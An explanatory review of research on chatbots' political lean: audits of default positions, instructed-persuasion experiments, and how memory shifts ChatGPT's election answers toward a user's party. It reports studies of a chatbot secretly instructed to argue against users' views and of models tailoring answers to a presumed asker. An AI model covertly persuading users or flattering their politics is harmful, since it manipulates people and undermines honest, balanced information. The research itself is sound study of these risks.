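# Political lean in chatbots and persuasion on instruction: what each shows about AI influence on opinion

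## What default lean and instructed persuasion mean

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People ask them about political topics such as taxes, elections and abortion. Researchers have studied the politics of chatbots in two largely separate ways. Some ask the models political questions and record which side the answers favour; most of these audits report a tilt to the left. Others have a chatbot argue an assigned position to members of the public and measure how far their opinions move; several of these experiments report larger shifts than campaign advertising produces.

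Default lean is the political tilt in a model's answers when nobody has told it which side to take. Instructed persuasion is a setup in which researchers or operators tell the model which position to argue. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, make much the same distinction, using the terms "latent bias" and "prompting bias". The two need separate names because neither audits of default lean nor experiments on instructed persuasion test whether left-leaning chatbots are moving the public to the left. The audits involve no users, and in the experiments a person picked the side the model argued.

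### How an assistant gets its behaviour

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant. Developers train it on examples of good replies, then collect ratings of its own replies from people or other models and adjust it to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. They often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these ratings so that they can score replies in large numbers.

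The last layer is the system prompt, hidden text that the developer places before the user's first message in each conversation to instruct the model how to behave. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how one developer handles the last two layers. In post-training, the company rewards replies that fit a written list of traits, including answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Its system prompt then instructs the model to give balanced information and no unsolicited political opinions. Anthropic reports that the prompt can change replies substantially, but not reliably. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with the neutrality instructions included in every conversation on the Claude.ai website.

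A lean can enter at any of these stages without anyone intending it. The training text may contain more arguments for one side, or better written ones. If raters prefer, on average, replies about wages that dwell on the hardship of low-paid workers, the model would learn from their ratings to dwell on it too, and so lean left.

Several comparisons point to post-training as the stage where most of the lean appears. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, gave the same policy survey to the base and post-trained versions of three models. The base versions mostly landed near the political centre and the post-trained versions close to the average strong Democrat. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, also found a weaker lean in base models than in their tuned versions, and *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reaches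 a similar conclusion about geopolitical bias. But a lean that first appears in post-training may still come partly from the earlier training text. Developers usually build the reward models that guide post-training from language models already trained on text, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that their scores can carry value biases from that text. Potter and colleagues say they cannot tell which part of the process was responsible.

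Neither default lean nor instructed persuasion requires a model to believe anything. Aldahoul and colleagues define a model's ideology as the fairly stable pattern of positions it expresses when questioned repeatedly, much as political scientists place legislators by their votes. Those positions can still depend on wording. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), swapping one contested term for another without changing the substance of the question flipped the side a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models (those anyone can download) and 4.2% for closed ones.

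There is also no agreed neutral point from which to measure political lean. Anthropic concedes that political bias has no accepted definition, and Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because it presupposes a neutral position that nobody has defined. A lean is always relative to a reference point, such as the median voter or a Wikipedia article.

### Degrees of instruction

There are several setups between a model left at its defaults and one built to change minds, and studies differ in which they use. The table shows answers to one question in six of these setups: should the US federal minimum wage rise from $7.25 an hour to $15? The answers are invented, for a case where the model has a mild default lean toward the increase and the operator wants people to oppose it.

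| Degree of instruction | What the developer or researcher does | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | Sends the user's question alone | Covers higher pay and possible job losses, then ends on a study that found few losses |
| Stay on topic | Adds hidden text that keeps the conversation on the minimum wage | Much the same, with the same emphasis when the user asks follow-up questions |
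| Give your own opinions | Demands an opinion but leaves the side free | "I think a gradual rise is justified" |
| Hold this stance | Assigns a side: against the increase | Answers the user's questions as an opponent of the increase would |
| Persuade the user | Assigns the same side and the aim of changing the user's mind | Asks what worries the user, then presses the case against with figures on closures and lost hours |
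| Persuasion training | Also trains a system to pick the replies that move people most | Makes the same case, using whichever of a dozen drafts is predicted to shift the user furthest |

Default lean and instructed persuasion differ in whether someone chose the model's side. Nobody chose one in the first three rows, and the imaginary model drifts toward the increase. In the last three, the operator tells it to argue the opposite, and it does. Real models switch sides just as easily. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models to argue assigned sides of 220 contested questions. All six argued either side at close to full strength, and the side they had picked in a separate forced choice made almost no difference. An experiment that assigns sides therefore measures how well a model can argue, and gives very little information about what it would have said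 if no side had been assigned.

The closest real counterpart to the stay-on-topic row is the unsteered condition in the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, where the model was told only to keep to the topic and behave naturally. Potter and colleagues used a system prompt that required every reply to include the model's subjective thoughts on the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, then the presumptive nominees for the 2024 US presidential election, and told the model to keep that instruction secret. The prompt named no favourite, so any tilt came from the model. But an ordinary assistant does not volunteer an opinion of the candidates in every message, so this setup may overstate the effect of an ordinary conversation.

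Shu and colleagues tested an assigned stance without an order to persuade. They gave a model political opinions drawn from survey data and then asked it to summarise historical events. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran a persuasion experiment on the same wage increase used in the table. One version of their prompt only asked the chatbot to persuade, and another also told it to rely on information. The simplest prompt in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, was "Be as persuasive as you can". For persuasion training, the same team used 56,283 conversations to teach a reward model to predict how far each reply would shift a person's belief, then had it choose among at least 12 candidate replies at every turn.

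Two things complicate applying the table outside the laboratory. First, consumer apps rarely run a model without a system prompt, so an audit that removes the prompt may describe a product few people use. In its comparison of models, Anthropic tested some with their system prompts and others without, and warned that such differences could affect the results. Second, users cannot see the system prompt. If a company used it to make the model argue for one side, that would be instructed persuasion even though the user saw an ordinary assistant. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built such an assistant, a general-purpose chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue in passing against each user's view of one policy whenever the conversation offered an opening.

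### Four things that need not go together

People often draw conclusions about public opinion from a model's score on a political test. That inference involves four separate quantities: the lean a model shows on a test, the lean in its ordinary answers, how much political content the user sees from it, and how much the user's opinion changes.

Tests usually force the model to choose. When some models declined to vote in the simulated election that Potter and colleagues ran, the team moved the election to "a virtual world" and demanded a reply that named one candidate. A model's forced answer can differ a great deal from what it tells someone who asks an open question. When Pradhan and colleagues forced choices on public policy, Muse Glimmer 30B took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 4%. But the two models looked nearly identical in their replies to a user who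 was thinking through the same questions. Both reached no verdict about 88% of the time, and Muse stated a view as its own in none of 282 policy replies.

Exposure to a chatbot's political lean depends more on users than on the model. Aldahoul and colleagues classified 42,300 conversations between ChatGPT and people in the United States, taken from a public collection, and found that 3.5% were political. The collection is not a random sample of all chatbot use, but it gives a rough idea of how many conversations a political lean could affect.

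Exposure to a political lean does not always persuade. Velez and colleagues point out that a person has to receive a persuasive message and also accept it. A reader may notice the lean and discount it, or may already agree. A balanced answer can also change someone's mind by supplying a fact they did not know.

An invented example shows how much the four can differ. Suppose 400 of a chatbot's 10,000 users ask about the minimum wage in a given year. Half of them, 200 people, get an answer that tilts toward raising it, and 10 of those people switch sides because of the answer. An audit would find a tilt in 50% of the answers. An experiment that paid people to have the tilted conversation would find that 5% switched sides. Among all 10,000 users, opinion would have moved by 0.1 percentage points.

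### Units

Studies report changes of mind in several units, the simplest of which is the percentage point. If 50 people in 100 support the wage increase without a conversation and 53 in 100 support it after one, the effect is 3 percentage points. But studies use the term for two different quantities. Chen and colleagues measured the share of people who expressed any support, counting indifference with opposition. Hackenburg and colleagues had people rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and reported the average change. On such a scale, everyone could move from 20 to 30, a 10-point effect, without anyone changing sides.

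An effect in standard deviations (SDs) is the shift in opinion divided by the spread of opinions in the sample, which allows comparison between studies with different scales. In the experiment by Shu and colleagues, a difference of 0.1 on a five-point scale equals 0.14 SD, because the standard deviation of the answers was about 0.7 points. SDs don't convert into percentage points of support at a fixed rate, because the conversion depends on how many people are close to switching between no and yes.

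An odds ratio compares the odds of something in two groups, where odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If support is 50% in one group and 60% in the other, the odds are 1 and 1.5, and the odds ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The same ratio can describe very different changes in support. For a group that starts at 90%, a ratio of 1.5 means a rise to only about 93%. The main ratios in Aldahoul and colleagues compare people who talked with a conservative-leaning model to people who talked with a liberal-leaning one, so the effects of the two models multiply. If each model shifted the odds by a factor of 1.25 toward its own side, the reported ratio would be about 1.56.

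An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone assigned to a group, whether or not they received the treatment. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to a chatbot, but only 500 discuss the topic with it. Those 500 move by 4 points and the others do not move. The intention-to-treat effect is 2 points, the average over all 1,000. Dividing that by 0.5, the share who discussed the topic, gives the 4-point effect among those reached, assuming that assignment had no effect on the rest. Aldahoul and colleagues use intention-to-treat in their main analysis, keeping 391 chats in which the participant never typed a word. Dropping these people would risk comparing the talkative members of one group with everyone in the other. The average over everyone assigned is also more useful for judging a chatbot's effect on a population, while the effect among people reached is closer to what a persuasion experiment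 measures.

### The question

A direct test of whether default lean moves people needs a model with no assigned side, a measured lean on the topic under discussion, and a comparison group. The choice of comparison group matters, and studies have chosen differently. Potter and colleagues compared people who talked with a model to people who wrote down their own political thoughts. Shu and colleagues used readers of Wikipedia, whose articles may have a slant of their own. Aldahoul and colleagues used people who had no conversation or a deliberately balanced one. A shift relative to any of these groups supports the idea that default lean influences people only if the shift is in the direction the model leans. A study that finds no shift may have been too small to detect a small effect, so its confidence interval, which shows which effects it can rule out, matters as much as its best estimate.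 For example, an estimate of half a point with an interval from −1 to 2 rules out a shift of 5 points but not a shift of 1 point.

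## Audits that compare models with voters, legislators and judges

Most evidence that chatbots lean left comes from structured audits. Researchers give a model a fixed list of political questions, usually with fixed answers to pick from, and compare its choices with those of parties, politicians or voters. This method is cheap and lets researchers put the same questions to every model, but it differs a great deal from ordinary use, since few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire.

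### Political questionnaires

Early audits used tests written for people. In 2024 David Rozado gave eleven political orientation tests to 24 models, and most came out left of centre, according to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026). In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models with Americans who had answered Pew Research Center surveys. They found that leading models' answers were closer to those of educated, liberal respondents than to those of the general public, according to Törnberg and Schimmel's *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026).

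Many audits used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 papers that had given the quiz to models and found that ten of the papers pushed the models to pick an option. Without the push, models often picked none, and the share of unusable answers ranged from about a quarter to 100% across the ten models the team tested. The team read 100 of these answers and found that 63 argued both sides of the proposition. Forcing a choice therefore makes many models take a side they otherwise would not.

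Small changes in wording also affected the results. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, moved its position on the chart by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Across ten phrasings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions. But it and the other model in this test stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart every time, so the result gives more reason to distrust the exact scores than the direction of the lean.

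In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models with a better instrument than the Political Compass, built from items in the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. They asked each item in 30 ways, mostly with free-text answers. The Political Compass exaggerated the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5. The scores still shifted with the prompt, but post-trained models leaned further left than base models.

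### How ideal-point scaling works

Aldahoul and colleagues replaced quizzes with decisions that real people had already made. They told 43 models to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives, a Supreme Court justice or a voter, and collected three sets of answers:

- votes on 1,221 bills and resolutions that came before Congress from 2007 onward, for comparison with 1,327 members;
- rulings on 1,749 Supreme Court cases from 2006 to 2026, for comparison with 16 justices (individual justices' votes were available for 1,444 of the cases);
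- answers to 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a national survey of 60,000 people.

Counting yes votes would not show who is left or right, because many bills pass with support from both parties. Political scientists use ideal-point scaling instead. The method gives each person a position on a line and each bill a dividing point, with likely supporters on one side and likely opponents on the other. In a common version, the probability that a person votes yes is

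P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's position, b is the bill's dividing point and a is how sharply the bill separates the two sides. Take a conservative bill with b = 0.5 and a = 2, on a line where higher numbers are more conservative. A member at 0 votes yes with a probability of 27%, and a member at 1 with a probability of 73%.

A computer searches for the positions and dividing points on a line that best reproduce all the votes. Researchers don't have to label bills liberal or conservative, because members who keep voting together end up close together. They only decide which end of the line is liberal and which is conservative. For the court, Aldahoul and colleagues fixed Antonin Scalia at the conservative end and Ruth Bader Ginsburg at the liberal end. A model's answers enter the calculation as one more voting record.

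The team used different techniques for the three groups. They estimated two dimensions for Congress. For voters, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of answers that best captures how respondents differ. That sum accounted for 32% of the variation in survey answers, so a single left-right line leaves out much of what voters disagree about.

### Moderate in Congress, Democratic among voters

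The models looked moderate compared with members of Congress. On the main party dimension, they were spread across nearly the whole gap between Democrats and Republicans. Most were more liberal than the median Democrat on the second dimension, which political scientists usually interpret as civil rights and social justice. Every model was to the left of Supreme Court justices John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, and the most liberal models were to the left of Ketanji Brown Jackson. Most still agreed with Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates, because the court decides many cases unanimously or nearly unanimously.

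The models' lean was much clearer on the survey. Every model scored below zero on the voter scale, where strong Republicans averaged about +4.2 and strong Democrats about −3. Even the most conservative models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were more liberal than the average woman in the survey and only slightly more conservative than the average weak Democrat.

The questions changed along with the comparison group, so the group alone may not explain the difference. A survey item names a policy, but the description of a bill or a court case often gives little sign of which side favors it. A model that cannot identify the sides will vote more or less at random and so appear moderate. Aldahoul and colleagues report how consistently each model sided with one party's majority. Converted into percentages, their figures imply that the median model split about 55 to 45 between the two blocs on court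 cases and 79 to 21 on bills. The median legislator sided with their own party about 95% of the time.

The models' order from liberal to conservative changed too. Phi 3.5 MoE was among the most liberal models as a legislator and among the most conservative as a voter, and GLM 5 Turbo was the reverse. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, was also among the most liberal as a member of Congress, but when the researchers shuffled the order of the answer options, its votes on bills agreed with each other no better than chance.

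A Swiss audit helps to separate the effect of the questions from that of the comparison group. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the questionnaire that 184 members of the Swiss National Council had filled in for Smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates. All 66 models clustered to the left of the parliament's average, nearest to two parties around the centre. Comparing models with legislators therefore does not make the models look neutral, at least when both answer the same plainly worded questions. The bills probably explain much of the moderation that Aldahoul and colleagues found when they compared models with Congress.

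### Strong positions on single issues

A model can score near the middle by taking moderate positions throughout or by taking strong positions that cancel out. To tell these apart, Aldahoul and colleagues also scored each model issue by issue, on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican.

| | Healthcare | Climate | Abortion | Immigration | Gun control | Police |
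|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.52 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | −0.21 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.44 |
| Mistral Large | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.34 | −0.46 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Grok 4 | −0.21 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.50 | 1.05 | −0.18 |

GPT-4o's positions were close to those of a straight-ticket Democrat. Mistral Large's were well to the left of strong Democrats' on immigration and close to strong Republicans' on policing. Across all models and issues, about half the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The liberal lean was strongest on healthcare, government spending and climate, and weaker on guns and immigration.

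These scores are coarse because each issue has only four to eight questions, so one changed answer can move a model's score a long way. Most of the models have identical healthcare scores. Although their positions were mixed, the models were about as consistent as strong partisans and more consistent than the median voter, measured by how often their answers switched between the liberal and the conservative option.

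### Wording and the imagined questioner

Aldahoul and colleagues repeated the survey with five other prompts to see whether the results depended on the prompt. Three changed a verb, one dropped the pretence of being a voter, and one asked the model to answer as a language model. They measured agreement with the original answers by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.77 for the changed verbs, 0.72 without the pretence and 0.62 for answers as a language model. For a model that supports half of the policies and opposes the other half, a kappa of 0.7 means that about 15% of its answers changed, which is enough to make its score on a single issue less precise but too little to remove its overall lean.

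The averages leave out ten models that took a side on fewer than half of the items under at least one prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro took a side on 87% of the items when reworded prompts asked it to play a voter, and on 2% when the prompt gave it no role. Its score on the voter scale describes the voter it played and may have little to do with what it tells users.

Models may also tailor their answers to whoever seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models the 500 Pew survey questions that divide the parties most. With no information about the asker, the models answered more like Democrats than like Republicans on 70–77% of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to 14–43%. The same sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%.

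For 30 of the questions, Törnberg and Schimmel then asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the asker's identity was not given, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. When asked to describe the likely asker, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits partly measure how models adapt their answers to a presumed left-leaning auditor.

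The swing probably overstates how much models accommodate users. A model could read the conservative sentence as a request to answer as a conservative would, and models that start on the left have more room to move right than left. Still, the finding limits what an audit can show about exposure, because a score based on answers to an anonymous questioner may not describe what a chatbot tells a user who has mentioned voting Republican.

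### Where the lean comes from

Aldahoul and colleagues compared base and post-trained models and found that post-training moved Qwen 2.5 7B left by 3.4 points on the 2022 survey, Falcon 3 by 2.9 and Llama 3.1 70B by 1.0. The largest of these shifts is nearly half the distance between strong Republicans and strong Democrats. On the 2024 survey, the shifts were 3.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points. The team ran each version ten times, five with the answer options reversed, and dropped a fourth model family because its base model always chose the option listed first.

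Llama moved least on the 2022 items because its base model was already on the liberal side. All three families ended near −2.75, which suggests that their developers' tuning methods shift models in a similar direction. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) offers one reason, arguing that the aims developers train for already favour the left.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) put more weight on the training text in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They classified samples of the data behind three open models. Only a few percent of the documents were political, but the text used for base models had 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. In the post-training data for one of these models, the ratio was between 4.5 and 6.3. In tests, their classifier missed more left-leaning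 documents than right-leaning ones, so it probably did not create the imbalance. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data and the stances of the models correlated at 0.88, and the correlation was already present in most of the base models.

These findings can be reconciled. A correlation across issues shows that models favour a policy most where their training text favours it most. It would stay just as high if post-training then moved every answer to the left by the same amount. The base models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested landed near the centre by giving a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers rather than moderate ones. The training text may set the pattern across issues, and post-training may then make the answers more consistent and move them further left. Three model families are too few to determine how much each stage contributes.

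### Whether larger models lean further left

*Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found that models with more parameters, the values adjusted during training, leaned further left on German politics. The researchers gave a handful of open models the 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German website that compares a voter's answers with party positions. They then calculated how far a parliament would tilt if each party won seats in proportion to its agreement with the model. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters tilted left by 9% on average, those with 32 billion by 14% and larger ones by 22%.

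Other audits do not find a steady trend with model size. Barmettler cites work in which size did not predict a model's position. In the voting data of Aldahoul and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 sided more with Democrats and the 70-billion-parameter version more with Republicans. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) suggests a partial explanation, as it reports a left-libertarian tendency mainly among larger post-trained models, the ones that engage reliably with the propositions. If small models answer partly at random, their scores will move toward the middle of any scale, and larger models will look more political because they answer more consistently.

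### Audits based on real decisions

The second half of Barmettler's study is the strongest challenge to the usual finding. He gave models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referenda held between 2021 and 2026 and told them to vote yes or no. On the Smartvote questionnaire, the eight models that gave enough usable answers had agreed more with the Social Democrats than with the centrist party Die Mitte, by 4 percentage points. On the referenda, they agreed more with Die Mitte, by 22 points, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

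One likely reason is caution about change. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects most proposals will look less left-wing even if it hasn't moved right on any issue.

Memorized results are another possible explanation for the shift toward the centre. GPT-5.4 matched the real outcome in 47 of the 48 votes. Barmettler argues that memorization could not explain the shift, and he found no significant drop in accuracy on referenda held after a model's release. But some of those comparisons used only eight votes, and a model that reproduced the winning side would look centrist if centrist parties usually backed the winners.

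The lean does not always disappear when models make concrete decisions. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on more than 15,000 motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. The models' positions were mostly centre-left and far from those of right-wing conservative parties. This team used older and smaller models than Barmettler did, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B, so the difference between the two studies' results could come from the models as easily as from the ballots.

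An audit of news summaries even found a tilt to the right. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles and measured the slant of the summaries. Most models over-represented right-leaning content, which made up as much as 66% of the output of one Gemma 3 model, while smaller Qwen2.5 models favoured the left. A model's questionnaire answers are evidently a poor guide to what it selects from articles.

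### Choosing a neutral point

There is no agreed neutral point, so each audit used its own. For the news summaries it was an equal share for each side, and for Barmettler it was the average member of the Swiss parliament. Exler and colleagues based theirs on the seating order in the German parliament, which puts the Greens exactly in the middle. By the same formula, the parliament that Germans elected in 2025 leans to the right, so a model that matched it perfectly would count as biased.

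Whether a model's answers fall left or right of center can depend on which reasonable definition of the center is used. On the issue scale of Aldahoul and colleagues, the midpoint between strong Democrats and strong Republicans is 0.5, but the median voter is below 0.5 on all eight issues in the 2022 survey. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.37 on climate, which is left of that midpoint but right of the median voter, who is at 0.14.

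Where models fall relative to parties also depends on the country's party system. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues placed models and parties on a common map. In the Netherlands, the models' economic positions matched those of centre-left parties, but on cultural questions they were closer to moderate and mildly traditional parties than to progressive ones. In Norway, much the same models were near the core of the progressive bloc.

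On survey questions about US policy, the models answer more like Democrats than like the median voter, and that result holds under most changes of wording. Their potential influence is best judged by comparing their answers on each topic with the views of their own users, because a lean can only win over people who do not already share it. An overall score is a poor guide to this because a model that leans left overall may argue the conservative side on guns, which is why Aldahoul and colleagues chose the models for their persuasion experiment issue by issue.

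## Audits of the political answers users receive

Chatbots usually answer open questions with several paragraphs. An answer that long can favour one side through the facts it includes or the space it gives each argument, without stating a position. To learn whether the lean chatbots show on tests also appears in ordinary use, researchers have to collect such answers and find a way to score them.

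### Refusals, length and tone

In 2024, Potter and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. In a simulated election that forced a choice, 16 of the 18 voted for Biden in all 100 runs. For a more natural test, they asked the models what Biden's and Trump's policies were on 45 topics, what positive effects those policies had, and what negative effects they had. They asked each model each of the 270 questions ten times, producing 48,600 answers.

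The models refused most often when asked about the negative effects of Biden's policies, declining 35.6% of those questions, against 16.9% for Trump's. On positive effects, they refused 15.8% of the questions about Biden's policies and 21.0% of those about Trump's. Their answers about benefits averaged 170 words for Biden's policies and 147 for Trump's, while their answers about drawbacks averaged 144 words for Biden's and 165 for Trump's.

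To measure tone, the team replaced the candidates' names with letters and ran a program that scores text by its positive and negative words. Even when the question was only what the policies were, the answers averaged 0.300 for Biden and 0.117 for Trump, where a higher score is more positive. Tone is weaker evidence of a lean than refusals are, because some of the gap may come from the policies themselves. An accurate description of a deportation programme, for example, contains more negative words than one of a childcare subsidy.

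A comparison with three base models helps distinguish between the two explanations. On the descriptive questions, the gap between the candidates was 0.127 for the base models and 0.184 for their tuned versions, so most of it existed before post-training. On the questions about negative effects, the gap was 0.012 for the base models and 0.117 for the tuned ones. Subject matter alone can't explain that increase, since both versions answered the same questions.

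### Real questions put to newer models

Potter and colleagues wrote their own questions, and few users ask for the drawbacks of a named politician's policies on 45 topics. Aldahoul and colleagues started from questions real users had asked. They took 1,019 political conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the public collection of ChatGPT chats and sent the user's first substantive political question in each to five newer models.

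Three other models, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral's Magistral, judged the answers. Each judge saw the question with all six answers, ChatGPT's original and the five new ones, in random order and without the models' names, and labelled each answer conservative, liberal or neutral. A label counted if at least two judges chose it. All three judges returned valid labels for 883 of the questions. The net liberal lean in the table is the percentage of answers labelled liberal minus the percentage labelled conservative, in percentage points.

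| Model | Conservative (%) | Neutral (%) | Liberal (%) | Net liberal lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ChatGPT answers | 6.5 | 80.8 | 12.8 | +6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4 | 66.2 | 20.4 | +7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1 | 79.4 | 16.6 | +12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 79.6 | 17.6 | +14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9 | 76.2 | 20.9 | +18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0 | 64.4 | 29.6 | +23.5 |

The lean carries over, but only to a minority of answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered these questions neutrally about four times in five, and most of its other answers were liberal. The questionnaire results were a poor predictor of which models would lean most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the most conservative models on the voter survey, yet here it leaned further left than Grok, DeepSeek or the original ChatGPT answers.

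The lean also depended on the topic. The newer models differed most from the original answers on criminal justice reform, racial justice, the death penalty, economic inequality and free education. On these topics the original answer was usually neutral, and most of the newer models gave a liberal one. A user who asks about prisons is therefore more likely to get a liberal answer than one who asks about foreign affairs.

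Grok's net figure is low because the model leaned conservative on war, the military and surveillance but liberal on criminal justice and economic systems. The collection also contains 66 requests about alternate histories involving the Nazis. The judges labelled 59% of Grok's answers to these requests conservative, which accounts for roughly a third of all its conservative labels. Such fiction is unlikely to influence anyone's view of current policy, and without these requests Grok's net lean would be further left.

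The judges often disagreed. Cohen's kappa averaged only 0.38 across pairs, and all three judges gave the same label 52–64% of the time. Random disagreement is more likely to hide differences between models than to create them, because the judges did not know which model had written which answer. A shared error would be more serious. Language models have political leans of their own, and if all three judges mistook a liberal framing for a neutral one, the table would understate how liberal the answers were. Labels from Democrats and Republicans on a sample of the answers would show whether this happened.

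Anthropic and Mistral each supplied both a judge and a judged model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged answers from older OpenAI models, although Aldahoul and colleagues describe the judges as coming from laboratories with no model under judgment. The two-vote rule limits the effect of this overlap, since no judge could label an answer alone.

### What users saw in their own accounts

The replay did not include users' earlier conversations. ChatGPT can draw on these through a feature called memory, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers. A Princeton University team measured the difference just before the 2026 midterm elections, as described in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026).

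The team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Between October 31 and November 3, a browser extension sent questions through each participant's own account and recorded the answers. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice, such as whom to support in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living matters most. Participants had told the researchers their party, but the researchers did not give this information to ChatGPT, which could infer their politics only from what they had typed in the past.

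ChatGPT words its answer to a question differently each time, even if nothing about the user has changed. To allow for this, the extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated all four answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) and were not told which had used memory. If two answers with the same setting differ by 0.5 points on average, and an answer with memory differs from one without by 0.6, the effect of memory is 0.1 points.

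Turning on the chatbot's memory increased the usual difference between answers by 0.12 SD, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 SD toward the participant's own party. The change was largest on news questions. The sources and tone differed little, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised.

The judges found open endorsements in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. One Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and scored −3. A change that large is far from typical, but it shows that the average change can be small even when a few users' answers change a great deal.

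The Algorithms+Elections Project published these preliminary results within a week of the election and warns that the numbers may change as it refines its methods and data. The shift toward the user's party was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but with 160 participants its exact size is uncertain.

Memory had a much smaller effect than stated identity did in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, where one sentence from a self-described conservative Republican reversed many of the models' answers. This may be because Törnberg and Schimmel put the user's politics directly before a forced choice, while in the memory study ChatGPT had to infer them from old conversations and could give a balanced answer.

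### Why it matters whom the slant follows

A chatbot that leans the same way with every user pushes them all in the same direction. If it persuades people, it can change which side has the majority. A chatbot that slants its answers toward each user's own politics pushes Democrats one way and Republicans the other. This may make both groups more certain and widen the gap between them, but the two shifts largely cancel out in overall opinion. It can also change fewer minds, since most of the people who receive the slanted answers already agree with them.

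A chatbot can have an overall political lean and also adjust its answers toward each user's party. Suppose its answers average −0.3 on the Princeton scale for a user it knows nothing about, and memory moves them 0.1 points toward the user's party. Democrats then see answers at −0.4 and Republicans at −0.2. An audit from a blank account would measure only the −0.3 lean, and a comparison of answers with memory on and off would measure only the 0.1-point shift.

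In this example, Republicans get more balanced answers with memory on than with it off. The result was similar for a real participant, a Republican who asked about the Ohio Senate race and cared most about prescription drug costs. The answer scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. An answer can therefore move toward a user's party without becoming less balanced.

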